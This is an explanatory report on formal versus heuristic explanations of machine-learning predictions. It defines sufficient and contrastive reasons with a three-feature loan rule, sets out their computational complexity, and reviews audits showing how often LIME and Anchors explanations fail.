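# Heuristic explanation methods for machine learning: their documented failures and the complexity of guaranteed explanations

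## What does an explanation claim, and what would guarantee it?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "fracture". Many modern models contain so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from them why an input led to a particular output. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain why. Most of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, which come after training and leave the model unchanged. Such an explanation may be a short list of features (the separate items of an input, like an applicant's income), a number for each feature, or a part of a neural network together with the behaviour researchers attribute to it.

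These accounts can be wrong about the model. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation of a bank's loan decision that was consistent with both an approved application and a declined one. The best-known methods carry this risk because they are heuristic, meaning that they return an explanation that may well be correct but don't prove that it has the property users rely on. LIME and Anchors, for example, query the model on sampled inputs and build the explanation from the outputs. A guarantee would be a proof that the explanation has a stated property over a stated set of inputs, either exactly or with a stated probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls explanations "model-precise" if they are defined in terms of the function the model computes, and contrasts them with model-agnostic explanations, such as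 those from LIME and Anchors.

### A loan rule with eight possible applicants

Suppose a bank's model uses three yes/no features: x1 is 1 if the applicant has an adequate income, x2 is 1 if there is collateral, and x3 is 1 if there is a guarantor. The bank approves the loan when income is adequate and there is collateral or a guarantor, so the model computes f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3). The table below lists the decision for every possible applicant.

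| Income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Decision (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (decline) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (decline) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (decline) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (decline) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (decline) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |

This rule is too simple to need an explanation, but it is a useful example because anyone can check a claim about it against eight rows. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a similar college-admission rule, in which the applicant must pass an entrance exam and must also have applied before, have a high grade average or have work experience.

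An instance is the particular input whose prediction needs explaining. One example is the applicant who has all three features, (1,1,1), and whom the bank approves. A completion is any input that results from fixing some of the instance's features and letting the others take any values. Fixing only this applicant's income leaves four completions: (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The terms come from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which considers only yes/no features for simplicity, but the ideas carry over to features with more values.

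Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "You got the loan because of your income." This is false if it means that the income was enough by itself, as the row (1,0,0) shows, but true if it means that the bank would have refused the same applicant without the income. Anyone who wants to prove an explanation correct must first choose between such readings.

### Four claims that sound alike

**"These features suffice."** A set of features S is a sufficient reason for an instance v if fixing the features in S at their values in v keeps the prediction the same for every completion. With ∀ for "for every", the condition is

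∀x: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

For the applicant (1,1,1), income and collateral together suffice, because the completions of {1,2} are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the bank approves both. Income and a guarantor also suffice, since the completions of {1,3} are (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), which the bank approves too. Income alone does not suffice, because (1,0,0) is a completion of {1} and the bank declines it. One such counterexample refutes the claim, however many other completions the bank approves. Collateral and a guarantor without income do not suffice either, because the bank declines (0,1,1).

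The full set {1,2,3} also trivially suffices. Barceló and colleagues point out that every instance is a sufficient reason for itself, and that a sufficient reason is more informative about the decision the fewer features it fixes.

**"No smaller set suffices."** The phrase is ambiguous. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is also sufficient, and it is smallest if no sufficient reason anywhere has fewer features. Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one can be far from smallest. Subset-minimality looks as if one had to test every subset of S, but Marques-Silva explains why removing single features is enough. Adding features to a sufficient reason never spoils it, so if some much smaller subset sufficed, then S with just one feature removed would suffice too. With ∃ for "there exists", subset-minimality of a sufficient S comes to

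∀t in S, ∃x: x agrees with v on S without t, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

For {1,2}, dropping collateral lets in the declined applicant (1,0,0), and dropping income lets in (0,1,0). So {1,2} is subset-minimal, and by the same test so is {1,3}. To be smallest is a stronger demand, because it ranges over all the sets of lower size, including those that share no feature with S:

∀T with fewer features than S, ∃x: x agrees with v on T, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

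Both loan reasons pass here as well, since no single feature suffices and neither does the empty set.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) recounts that the subset-minimal notion was introduced in 2018 as a "PI-explanation" (PI for prime implicant, a term from logic) and became a "sufficient reason" in Darwiche and Hirth's paper. For them, a sufficient reason is minimal by definition. Barceló and colleagues use the term without requiring minimality, as this report does. Marques-Silva calls the subset-minimal kind an abductive explanation and the unrestricted kind a weak abductive explanation.

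The approved applicant, (1,1,1), has two subset-minimal reasons. Darwiche and Hirth allow the sentence "the decision was made because of these properties" only when there is exactly one such reason. We can therefore say that the bank approved (1,1,0), who has no guarantor, because of income and collateral, but we can't make such a statement about (1,1,1). Darwiche and Hirth call the disjunction of all the subset-minimal reasons the complete reason, which for (1,1,1) is "income, and collateral or a guarantor".

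**"Changing these flips the result."** A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values one can change so that the prediction changes, with every other feature left alone:

∃x: x agrees with v on every feature outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

For (1,1,1), the set {1} is a contrastive reason because removing the income gives (0,1,1), which the bank declines. The set {2,3} is also a contrastive reason, because removing both the collateral and the guarantor gives (1,0,0), which the bank declines. Removing only one of them does not change the decision, so {2,3} is subset-minimal, but it is not smallest, since {1} has a single feature. Calling {2,3} a contrastive reason is a weak claim, because it requires only one refusal among the four ways to set collateral and guarantor with income fixed, and here there is exactly one.

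The row (1,0,0) shows both that income does not suffice and that changing collateral and guarantor flips the result. In general, a set S fails to suffice exactly when the features outside S form a contrastive reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that each subset-minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every subset-minimal contrastive reason, and that the same holds with the two kinds swapped. In the loan case, the sufficient reasons {1,2} and {1,3} are the minimal sets that share a feature with both contrastive reasons, {1} and {2,3}. Anyone who has the complete list of one kind can therefore compute the other without querying the model again.

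**"These suffice with probability p."** The precision of a set S is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one fixes the features in S and draws the rest from a stated distribution. If all completions are equally likely, precision is a ratio of counts:

(number of completions x of S with f(x) = f(v)) / (number of all completions of S) ≥ p.

Income alone has precision 3/4, since the bank approves three of the four completions of {1}. Collateral alone has precision 1/2. A sufficient reason has precision 1. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies this uniform version of precision, which weights all completions equally.

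An explanation's precision depends on the stated distribution. Suppose that collateral and a guarantor are each present with probability 0.9, independently. Then the precision of {1} is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If each is present with probability 0.1, the same explanation of the same model has precision 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A precision figure therefore means very little without its distribution. Sufficiency over all completions needs no distribution, but it counts applicants who may never occur in practice.

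Precision also differs from sufficiency in that fixing more features can lower it. For the declined applicant (0,1,1), the probability that a random applicant is also refused is 5/8 when no features are fixed. Fixing the collateral lowers it to 1/2, since collateral favours approval. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat this failure of monotonicity as a main source of difficulty, because when precision can fall and rise again, checking that no single feature can be removed from an explanation no longer proves that no larger group can be removed.

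Researchers moved to the probabilistic claim because, as Bassan and colleagues report, the absolute claim often needs so many features that the explanation is of little use. This is reasonable as long as users know which claim they are getting. Darwiche and Hirth regard the outputs of LIME and Anchors as approximations of subset-minimal sufficient reasons. They adopt existing terms for two kinds of error, calling an approximation optimistic if it is a strict subset of such a reason and pessimistic if it is a strict superset. For the approved applicant, {1} would be optimistic and {1,2,3} pessimistic. The pessimistic answer only adds an unnecessary feature, but the optimistic one leads an applicant with an adequate income and nothing else to expect a loan that the bank will refuse.

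All of these claims are local, meaning they concern one instance, while a global claim concerns all inputs. Bassan and colleagues call S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input. For the loan rule, only the full set {1,2,3} qualifies, because each feature affects the decision for some applicant. They also define a softer version that averages precision over inputs. Under uniform inputs, income alone scores 13/16, because applicants without income are always refused and two random applicants with income receive the same decision with probability 5/8. Marques-Silva instead uses "global" for a set of feature values that forces a given output wherever it occurs. For refusal, "no income" is one such set, and "no collateral and no guarantor" is another.

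### What it takes to settle each claim

With three features, we can read the answer off the table. With 50 yes/no features, the table has 2^50 rows, about 1.1 quadrillion, and 10 more features multiply that by about a thousand. Computational complexity theory studies which questions can be answered without enumerating every case, and classifies questions by how the computation they require grows with the size of the input. Here the input consists of the description of the model, the instance and, if the claim mentions one, the set of features.

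The class P contains the yes/no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Running an ordinary model once takes polynomial time. Computer scientists use P as a rough definition of "feasible".

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that can be checked in polynomial time. One such question is whether a set of features is a contrastive reason. The witness is a changed application, which one can check by running the model on it and comparing the output with the original. Finding a witness may be harder than checking one, because there may be an astronomical number of candidates.

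A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short witness, as every "yes" answer does in NP. The question "Do these features suffice?" is in coNP because a single counterexample, such as (1,0,0), proves that they don't. Proving that they do requires ruling out every counterexample, and no known form of short proof works for all models. Heuristic methods that test an explanation on samples can therefore refute it, but they can't establish sufficiency by testing unless they check every relevant input.

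The next class up is Σ₂ᵖ (read "Sigma-2-p"), whose questions ask whether something exists that meets a condition in every case. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has this form, written ∃S ∀x. A proposed set S is not an easily checked witness, because checking it is already a coNP question. Barceló and colleagues describe the class as NP with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. Showing that a reason of size k is the smallest requires showing that the answer for k − 1 is "no".

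Finding a subset-minimal reason takes much less computation than finding a shortest one. Start from all three features of (1,1,1) and try to drop each in turn. Without income, the remaining set {2,3} has the counterexample (0,1,1), so income stays. Without collateral, {1,3} still suffices, so collateral goes. Without the guarantor, only {1} would remain, and (1,0,0) is a counterexample, so the guarantor stays. This gives {1,3} after three questions, and a different order would have given {1,2}. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) states the general result for logical formulas. A subset-minimal reason can be found with a linear number of calls to a program that solves NP problems, whereas computing the shortest is hard for Σ₂ᵖ. An algorithm that guarantees subset-minimality can meet that guarantee and still return a reason of 40 features when one of 5 exists.

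Computing precision involves counting, and the relevant complexity class is #P ("sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether a witness exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the witnesses. Barceló and colleagues formulate the explanation query as counting the completions to which the model gives output 1. Deciding whether precision reaches a threshold p belongs to a related class, PP. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this decision problem is PP-hard for general Boolean circuits but in coNP when p = 1, because a single counterexample then shows that the threshold is not met. Finding a small set that reaches the threshold involves both searching among sets and counting completions for each.

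Sampling helps most with counting, though. Wäldchen and colleagues trace the hardness of the threshold question to cases in which the true probability is extremely close to p, and in practice few people care whether a precision is minutely above or below a threshold such as 0.95. Suppose the prediction stays the same in 100 randomly drawn completions. If the precision were below 0.97, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.97 to the power 100 is about 0.048). The sample therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, a precision of at least 0.97 under the distribution it was drawn from. It does not guarantee sufficiency, because with 50 free features, a thousand of the quadrillion completions could be counterexamples and the 100 draws would almost certainly miss them all.

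### What "hard" and "complete" mean

A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

The standard NP-complete problem, satisfiability (SAT), asks whether some assignment of values to variables makes all n clauses in a list true, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. Marques-Silva translates this into a question about a random forest, a model in which decision trees vote and the majority decides. The forest has one small tree per clause, which votes 1 exactly when that clause is true, and n − 1 trees that always vote 0. Output 1 needs n of the 2n − 1 votes, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true. Anyone who could quickly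 decide whether a forest ever outputs 1 could therefore solve SAT quickly. In the loan setting, the question would be whether the bank's forest approves anybody at all. The difficulty of deciding the explanation claims themselves varies greatly with the kind of model.

Hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every model and every instance, but leave open whether a method could be fast on the models people train in practice. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own analysis. Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that computationally hard problems cannot be solved at scale, noting that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. But those successes are on formulas that engineers have given the solvers, and they do not bound the running time on a new formula.

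The other reservation is that the classes might not differ. Most computer scientists believe that P is different from NP, that Σ₂ᵖ lies strictly above NP, and that counting is harder still, but nobody has proved any of this. If P equalled NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would also collapse into P, and there would be a fast algorithm for finding a smallest sufficient reason for any model that runs in polynomial time. Exact counting might still be hard.

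## Why were the widely used methods built without guarantees?

The designers of LIME, SHAP and Anchors acknowledged that exact explanations can take a lot of computation, but this was only one of their reasons for doing without guarantees. They wanted tools that would work on any model, and they had no record of the true reasons for a model's predictions to check the output against. They also cared a great deal about whether explanations helped people, which calls for experiments more than proofs.

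### Explaining any model from its outputs alone

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the instance. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wanted it to treat the original model as a black box, partly because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable and partly so that it would also work on future classifiers. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), they added that a company could replace its model without teaching its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and that an engineer could compare a random forest with a neural network in the same format.

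This choice alone rules out a proof of sufficiency in most cases. As the previous section explained, sampled outputs can refute a claim of sufficiency but can't establish it unless they cover every completion. The 15,000 samples per explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues drew in their experiments cover only a tiny fraction of the completions for a review of 50 different words. A proof therefore needs either access to the model's internals or an assumption about the model. Sampling can still support a statistical claim, such as the one Anchors makes.

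Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they asked only for faithfulness near the instance. They also capped the number of words in an explanation so that people could read it. Finding the best explanation under that cap is intractable, so LIME approximates it with standard regression methods. With 5,000 samples, it explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance, and suggested estimating the fit on the samples and showing it to the user.

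In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made a similar compromise for SHAP, which scores each feature by its average contribution as features are added in every possible order. Computing their regression method in full takes a number of steps that grows as 2^M for M features, so they estimate the scores from samples. They also offer two optional simplifying assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is linear, though few people would use SHAP on a model they believed was linear.

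### No record of the true reasons

A bank can check its credit model against later repayments, but it can't check explanations in a similar way because nobody has a list of the reasons behind a neural network's predictions.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, described problems with two obvious ways to test an explanation. One test changes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the credit falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, which penalises a correct explanation when the model uses the background. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a flaw in the explanation method from a flaw in the model or a side effect of altering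 the data, so they turned to axioms and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them.

Ribeiro and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any instance. They therefore knew which features mattered and could check whether LIME's explanations included them. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered over 90% of these features on average. This is evidence of faithfulness, but the models were simple enough to read directly, and the result may not hold for a deep network. Recovering 90% of the features also doesn't guarantee a sufficient set, since a single missing feature can allow a counterexample.

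Testing an explanation method also requires a definition of success, and researchers had little agreement on one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning and that researchers claimed it for their models anyway. Some meant that a person could step through the whole calculation, while others meant that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning. He asked anyone offering post-hoc explanations to fix a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise found little consensus on what interpretability was or how to measure it. They wrote that researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application or declared a class of models interpretable and optimised within it, and that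 both approaches relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) took up these complaints and argued that fixing the technical faults of individual methods was not enough, and that researchers also had to ask what had allowed those faults to arise.

Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, also gives a deeper reason for the vagueness: people ask for explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a model. A hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to optimise directly for ethics. Nor can anyone list every situation in which a complex system might fail. People therefore ask for an explanation so that they can judge for themselves. A proof needs a precise statement, so it is understandable that few researchers looked for proofs. But this only partly excuses them. Even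 if the fairness of a loan decision is hard to define, the claim that income and collateral suffice for the decision is precise, and anyone judging its fairness needs that claim to be true.

### Judging explanations by their effect on people

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Ten of the 27 said they trusted the model, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

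They also asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One had learned from accidental features, such as words in the headers of newsgroup posts. It scored higher than the other, a cleaned-up version, on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations were good at picking the better classifier. LIME helped them most, but they also did well with a cruder method that removed influential words until the prediction changed. Success at this task is therefore a poor measure of how exact an explanation is.

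In the wolf experiment, the researchers knew the explanation was right because they had planted the flaw themselves. Someone with an ordinary model can't check an explanation this way. When Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this kind of explanation enhances trust because it shows the model is not acting unreasonably. It shows this only if the explanation is faithful. Lipton warned that a method tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands could produce "misleading but plausible explanations", much as admissions officers may cite "leadership" for decisions that disguise discrimination. Lundberg and Lee also counted agreement with human intuition in SHAP's favour, although an accurate explanation should conflict with intuition if the model works strangely.

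A stricter test is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model will do next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, put this question at the core of interpretability. They then used it to compare LIME with their newer method, which returns rules such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin report a study of 26 students, who could answer "I don't know" when unsure. One task was to predict a model's answers to questions about a picture:

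| Explanation seen | Questions attempted | Correct among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 71.5% | 57.5% |
| One anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

The LIME explanation made students far more willing to answer but no more accurate. Their accuracy fell slightly, though with so few participants this could be chance. On a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one LIME explanation raised accuracy from 83.1% to 98.1%, but accuracy fell to 72.9% after a second. The inventors of both methods ran this small study, but it tested whether people apply an explanation to cases where it doesn't hold, which the wolf experiment did not.

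### What the existing proofs cover

Some of these methods do come with theorems. The question is whether the property in the theorem is the one that users rely on.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, only one way of dividing the credit has three properties. First, the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, a feature absent from the instance scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score doesn't fall. They pointed out that LIME's settings, which its designers chose heuristically, don't satisfy all three.

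If all eight possible applicants in the previous section's loan example are equally likely, the average decision is 3/8. For applicant (1,1,1), the exact SHAP scores divide the remaining 5/8 into 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for collateral and the guarantor. No other division has all three properties. But the theorem does not imply that income was nearly enough or that a guarantor hardly matters. The bank refuses applicants with income alone, and for an applicant with income but no collateral, the decision depends on whether there is a guarantor. The theorem also concerns exact scores, while for complex models the software usually returns estimates.

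Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients, its sensitivities to small changes in each feature, between a neutral baseline (such as a black image) and the input. Its axioms exclude some real defects. For example, if the output of a one-feature model rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a method that used only the gradient there would give the feature no credit for the rise. Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out, and they also require a score of zero for any feature on which the model does not depend.

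A feature with a score of zero can still affect the output, though users may well assume otherwise. For example, let the model be f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), so that the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, yet resetting x2 to 0 would drop the output to 0. The Shapley approach gives each feature 1/2 and satisfies the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The axioms therefore do not determine which feature deserves the credit, even for a function this simple.

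The original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients also had to be corrected. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to them, and prove four new versions. Such a theorem shows that no other method in a certain class meets certain requirements, but a doctor using the method still has to decide whether those requirements match her own.

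Anchors comes closest to proving what its users want. Ribeiro and colleagues look for a rule A that satisfies

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where prec(A) is the rule's precision, and they set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. They settled for this statistical bound because computing the precision exactly is intractable for an arbitrary model and distribution. The bound holds for the distribution from which the method draws its altered inputs, and this may be far from the inputs a user has in mind. For images, the method keeps the parts named in the rule and pastes another picture over the rest. Its designers call this distribution "quite unrealistic", and some of the resulting "beagles" are underwater or have a human body.

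For tabular data, the method samples real records, and the bound was a good guide to precision on unseen cases. Simulated users who applied anchors to unseen test cases were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. Those who applied LIME's explanations to every case were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But a precision of 0.95 still allows one exception in twenty, so the proof does not justify reading a rule as "these features suffice".

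### Models that need no explanation afterwards

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. If people can follow the model itself, they don't need a separate explanation that might be wrong. In the 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she and her colleagues complained that reviews of the field had all failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

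Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, had already made the main argument on the other side. They thought that no short set of rules could judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately, because the vocabulary is large and words such as "not" interact with others. But they conceded that interpretable models may be preferable when they are as accurate as black boxes on a few carefully chosen features, and that law or ethics may require exact explanations in some domains. For a loan model with a dozen features, the two positions may not differ much.

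Another objection is that "interpretable" models can be hard to interpret. Lipton noted that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, argues that even small trees need not give succinct explanations. For example, a correct tree for the loan rule could test for collateral first, then for a guarantor if there is no collateral, and only then for income. An applicant with a guarantor but neither income nor collateral would get a refusal that cites all three results, although the lack of income alone was enough. This objection seems to me weaker than the charge against post-hoc methods, because the tree's explanation is longer than necessary but still sufficient for the refusal, whereas a heuristic explanation may be false.

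Most research has continued without guarantees, as Marques-Silva noted in 2023, counting feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP, among the most widely used approaches. Sampling lets a method work on any class of model, but gives no strict guarantee that its explanations are correct or minimal. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) describes this trade-off, which LIME's designers also made in 2016. The alternative is to reason about the model itself, but according to Marques-Silva, the best-known limitation of that approach is its difficulty scaling to complex models.

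## How often are LIME and Anchors explanations wrong?

For a model of modest size, a program can test an explanation against every possible input. In a 2019 audit of this kind, most explanations from both LIME and Anchors failed on four of five datasets. How much that matters depends on what the two methods are meant to provide.

### From altered inputs to an explanation

Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, describe a large class of explanation methods that first alter ("perturb") the instance and then generate something interpretable from the results. LIME, one such method, makes altered copies of the instance, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the instance, and fits a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted outputs. The features in the formula and their coefficients are the explanation.

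Take the loan applicant (1,1,1) and the rule f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where the features are income, collateral and a guarantor. There are only eight possible inputs, so suppose LIME tries each of them once, and suppose a copy's weight halves with every feature that differs from the applicant's. Then (1,1,1) has weight 1, (1,0,1) has weight 1/2, and (0,0,0) has weight 1/8. The best-fitting formula is

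−8/27 + (8/9)x1 + (2/9)x2 + (2/9)x3.

Income gets four times the coefficient of collateral or a guarantor, which is a fair summary of the rule. But if the user asks for a single feature, LIME keeps income, and the best formula becomes (8/9)x1. This formula gives the same score to everyone with an income, including (1,0,0), whom the bank refuses. If the user asks for two features, LIME keeps income and one of the others, and either pair is a sufficient reason. So in this example, whether LIME's features are sufficient depends on how many the user chooses to ask for.

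The coefficients also depend on the weighting. If each changed feature divides a copy's weight by ten instead of two, income's coefficient rises to 0.99, and those for collateral and guarantor fall from 0.22 to 0.08. Collateral seems to matter less in this narrower neighbourhood because the applicant can lose either the collateral or the guarantor and still get the loan. Losing both leads to a refusal, but copies with two changes now have very little weight.

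Anchors builds a rule instead of a formula. In Ribeiro and colleagues' basic version, the search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input. Each round forms candidate rules by adding one more of the instance's feature values, estimates each candidate's precision from altered inputs that satisfy it, and keeps the best. The search stops when there is enough confidence that the current rule's precision reaches a threshold τ.

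Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate rule would waste runs of the model on poor candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat each round as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one run of the model on an altered input. The method keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It samples only the candidate with the highest average so far and whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound, until the first one's lower bound exceeds the second one's upper bound, to within a small tolerance. If the chosen rule's interval still contains τ, the method draws more samples to determine whether the rule meets that threshold.

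For (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally likely, the empty rule has precision 3/8. Adding income raises this to 3/4, while adding collateral or a guarantor raises it only to 1/2, so the search picks income first. With τ = 0.7, it stops there and returns "income, therefore approve", although the bank refuses one in four of the applicants this rule covers. With τ = 0.95, it goes on to {1,2} or {1,3}, which both have precision 1.

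But the higher threshold helps only under this distribution. When collateral and a guarantor are each 90% likely, income alone has precision 0.99, so it also passes the 0.95 threshold.

Anchors is also designed to select short rules. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the one with the greatest coverage, the share of sampled inputs to which the rule applies. With all eight inputs equally likely, {1} covers half of them and {1,2} covers a quarter. Newer versions keep this aim. *MAnchors* (2025), for example, speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, but still defines the target as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

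### Searching for counterexamples with a solver

Neither LIME nor Anchors checks whether some input outside its sample breaks the explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, made that check for boosted trees, a widely used kind of model built from many small decision trees. Each class has its own trees, whose scores are added up, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

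They first rewrote the model as a set of constraints. Every yes/no feature becomes a true-or-false variable, every tree's score becomes a numerical variable, and every path through a tree becomes an if-then statement. A tree that tests whether an animal has a tail, for example, might become "if tail, then score = −0.0547" and "if no tail, then score = 0.0079". Further constraints add up the scores for each class. To test an explanation, they also required that the input agree with the instance on the features in the explanation and that a different class win. They then ran an SMT solver, which is similar to a SAT solver but can also handle arithmetic. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that there is none, the explanation is a sufficient reason.

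Their running example is a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one feature tested per tree. The reptile tree gives 0.0290 to a venomous animal and −0.0445 to any other. Only the amphibian tree tests for a tail. A pit viper is venomous and has a tail, so it scores 0.0290 as a reptile and −0.0547 as an amphibian. No other class scores above −0.0537, so the model correctly predicts "reptile".

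Anchors explained the viper's prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". (This example treats the viper as toothless, although vipers have fangs.) But a toad also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. It is not venomous and has no tail, so it scores −0.0445 as a reptile and 0.0079 as an amphibian, and the model predicts "amphibian". The toad is in the same dataset, so this counterexample is a realistic input rather than an artificial one generated by a solver.

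The rule has other problems besides the toad. None of the seven trees tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule's features cannot affect the model's output. The rule also omits venom and tails, the two features that decide between the viper and the toad. Ignatiev and colleagues computed a sufficient reason for the same prediction: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Venom is unnecessary because these six features keep every other class's score at −0.0537 or below, so the model predicts reptile even when that class scores −0.0445.

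The audit used models with 50 trees per class, trained on five public datasets. Three came from the Anchors designers' own experiments: *adult* (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), *lending* (whether a loan will go bad) and *recidivism* (whether a released prisoner will reoffend). The other two were *compas* (the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend) and *german* (credit risk). LIME and Anchors each explained the prediction for every distinct record.

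| Dataset | Distinct records | LIME: counterexample exists | Anchors: counterexample exists | LIME: sufficient and subset-minimal | Anchors: sufficient and subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
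| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The remaining explanations were sufficient but included at least one unnecessary feature. This was rare for Anchors (at most 1.7% of explanations) but more common for LIME (20.6% on *compas*). Ignatiev and colleagues call every explanation with a counterexample "optimistic". They use the word more loosely than Darwiche and Hirth do, because such an explanation may name irrelevant features as well as omit necessary ones, as the viper rule does.

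The lengths of the explanations account for much of the difference between datasets. On *lending*, the average anchor had 1.3 features and the average subset-minimal reason had 1.4, so Anchors had little to miss. On *german*, the average anchor had 2.2 features, whereas even the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3. Most anchors there were probably too short to suffice, whichever features they included.

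LIME's failures have a different cause. The user must specify how many features LIME returns, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a subset-minimal reason they had already computed. Every record therefore had a sufficient set of that size, but on *recidivism* LIME returned an insufficient set 94.1% of the time. Ordinary users don't know the right size, so they may get worse results.

LIME doesn't guarantee a sufficient set of features. It returns coefficients, which the audit discarded in order to treat LIME as a feature selector. The figures show that it is unsafe to read a list of LIME's top features as meaning "the model decided this because of these features", if "because" means that the features were enough. They don't show that LIME's formula is a bad approximation near the instance.

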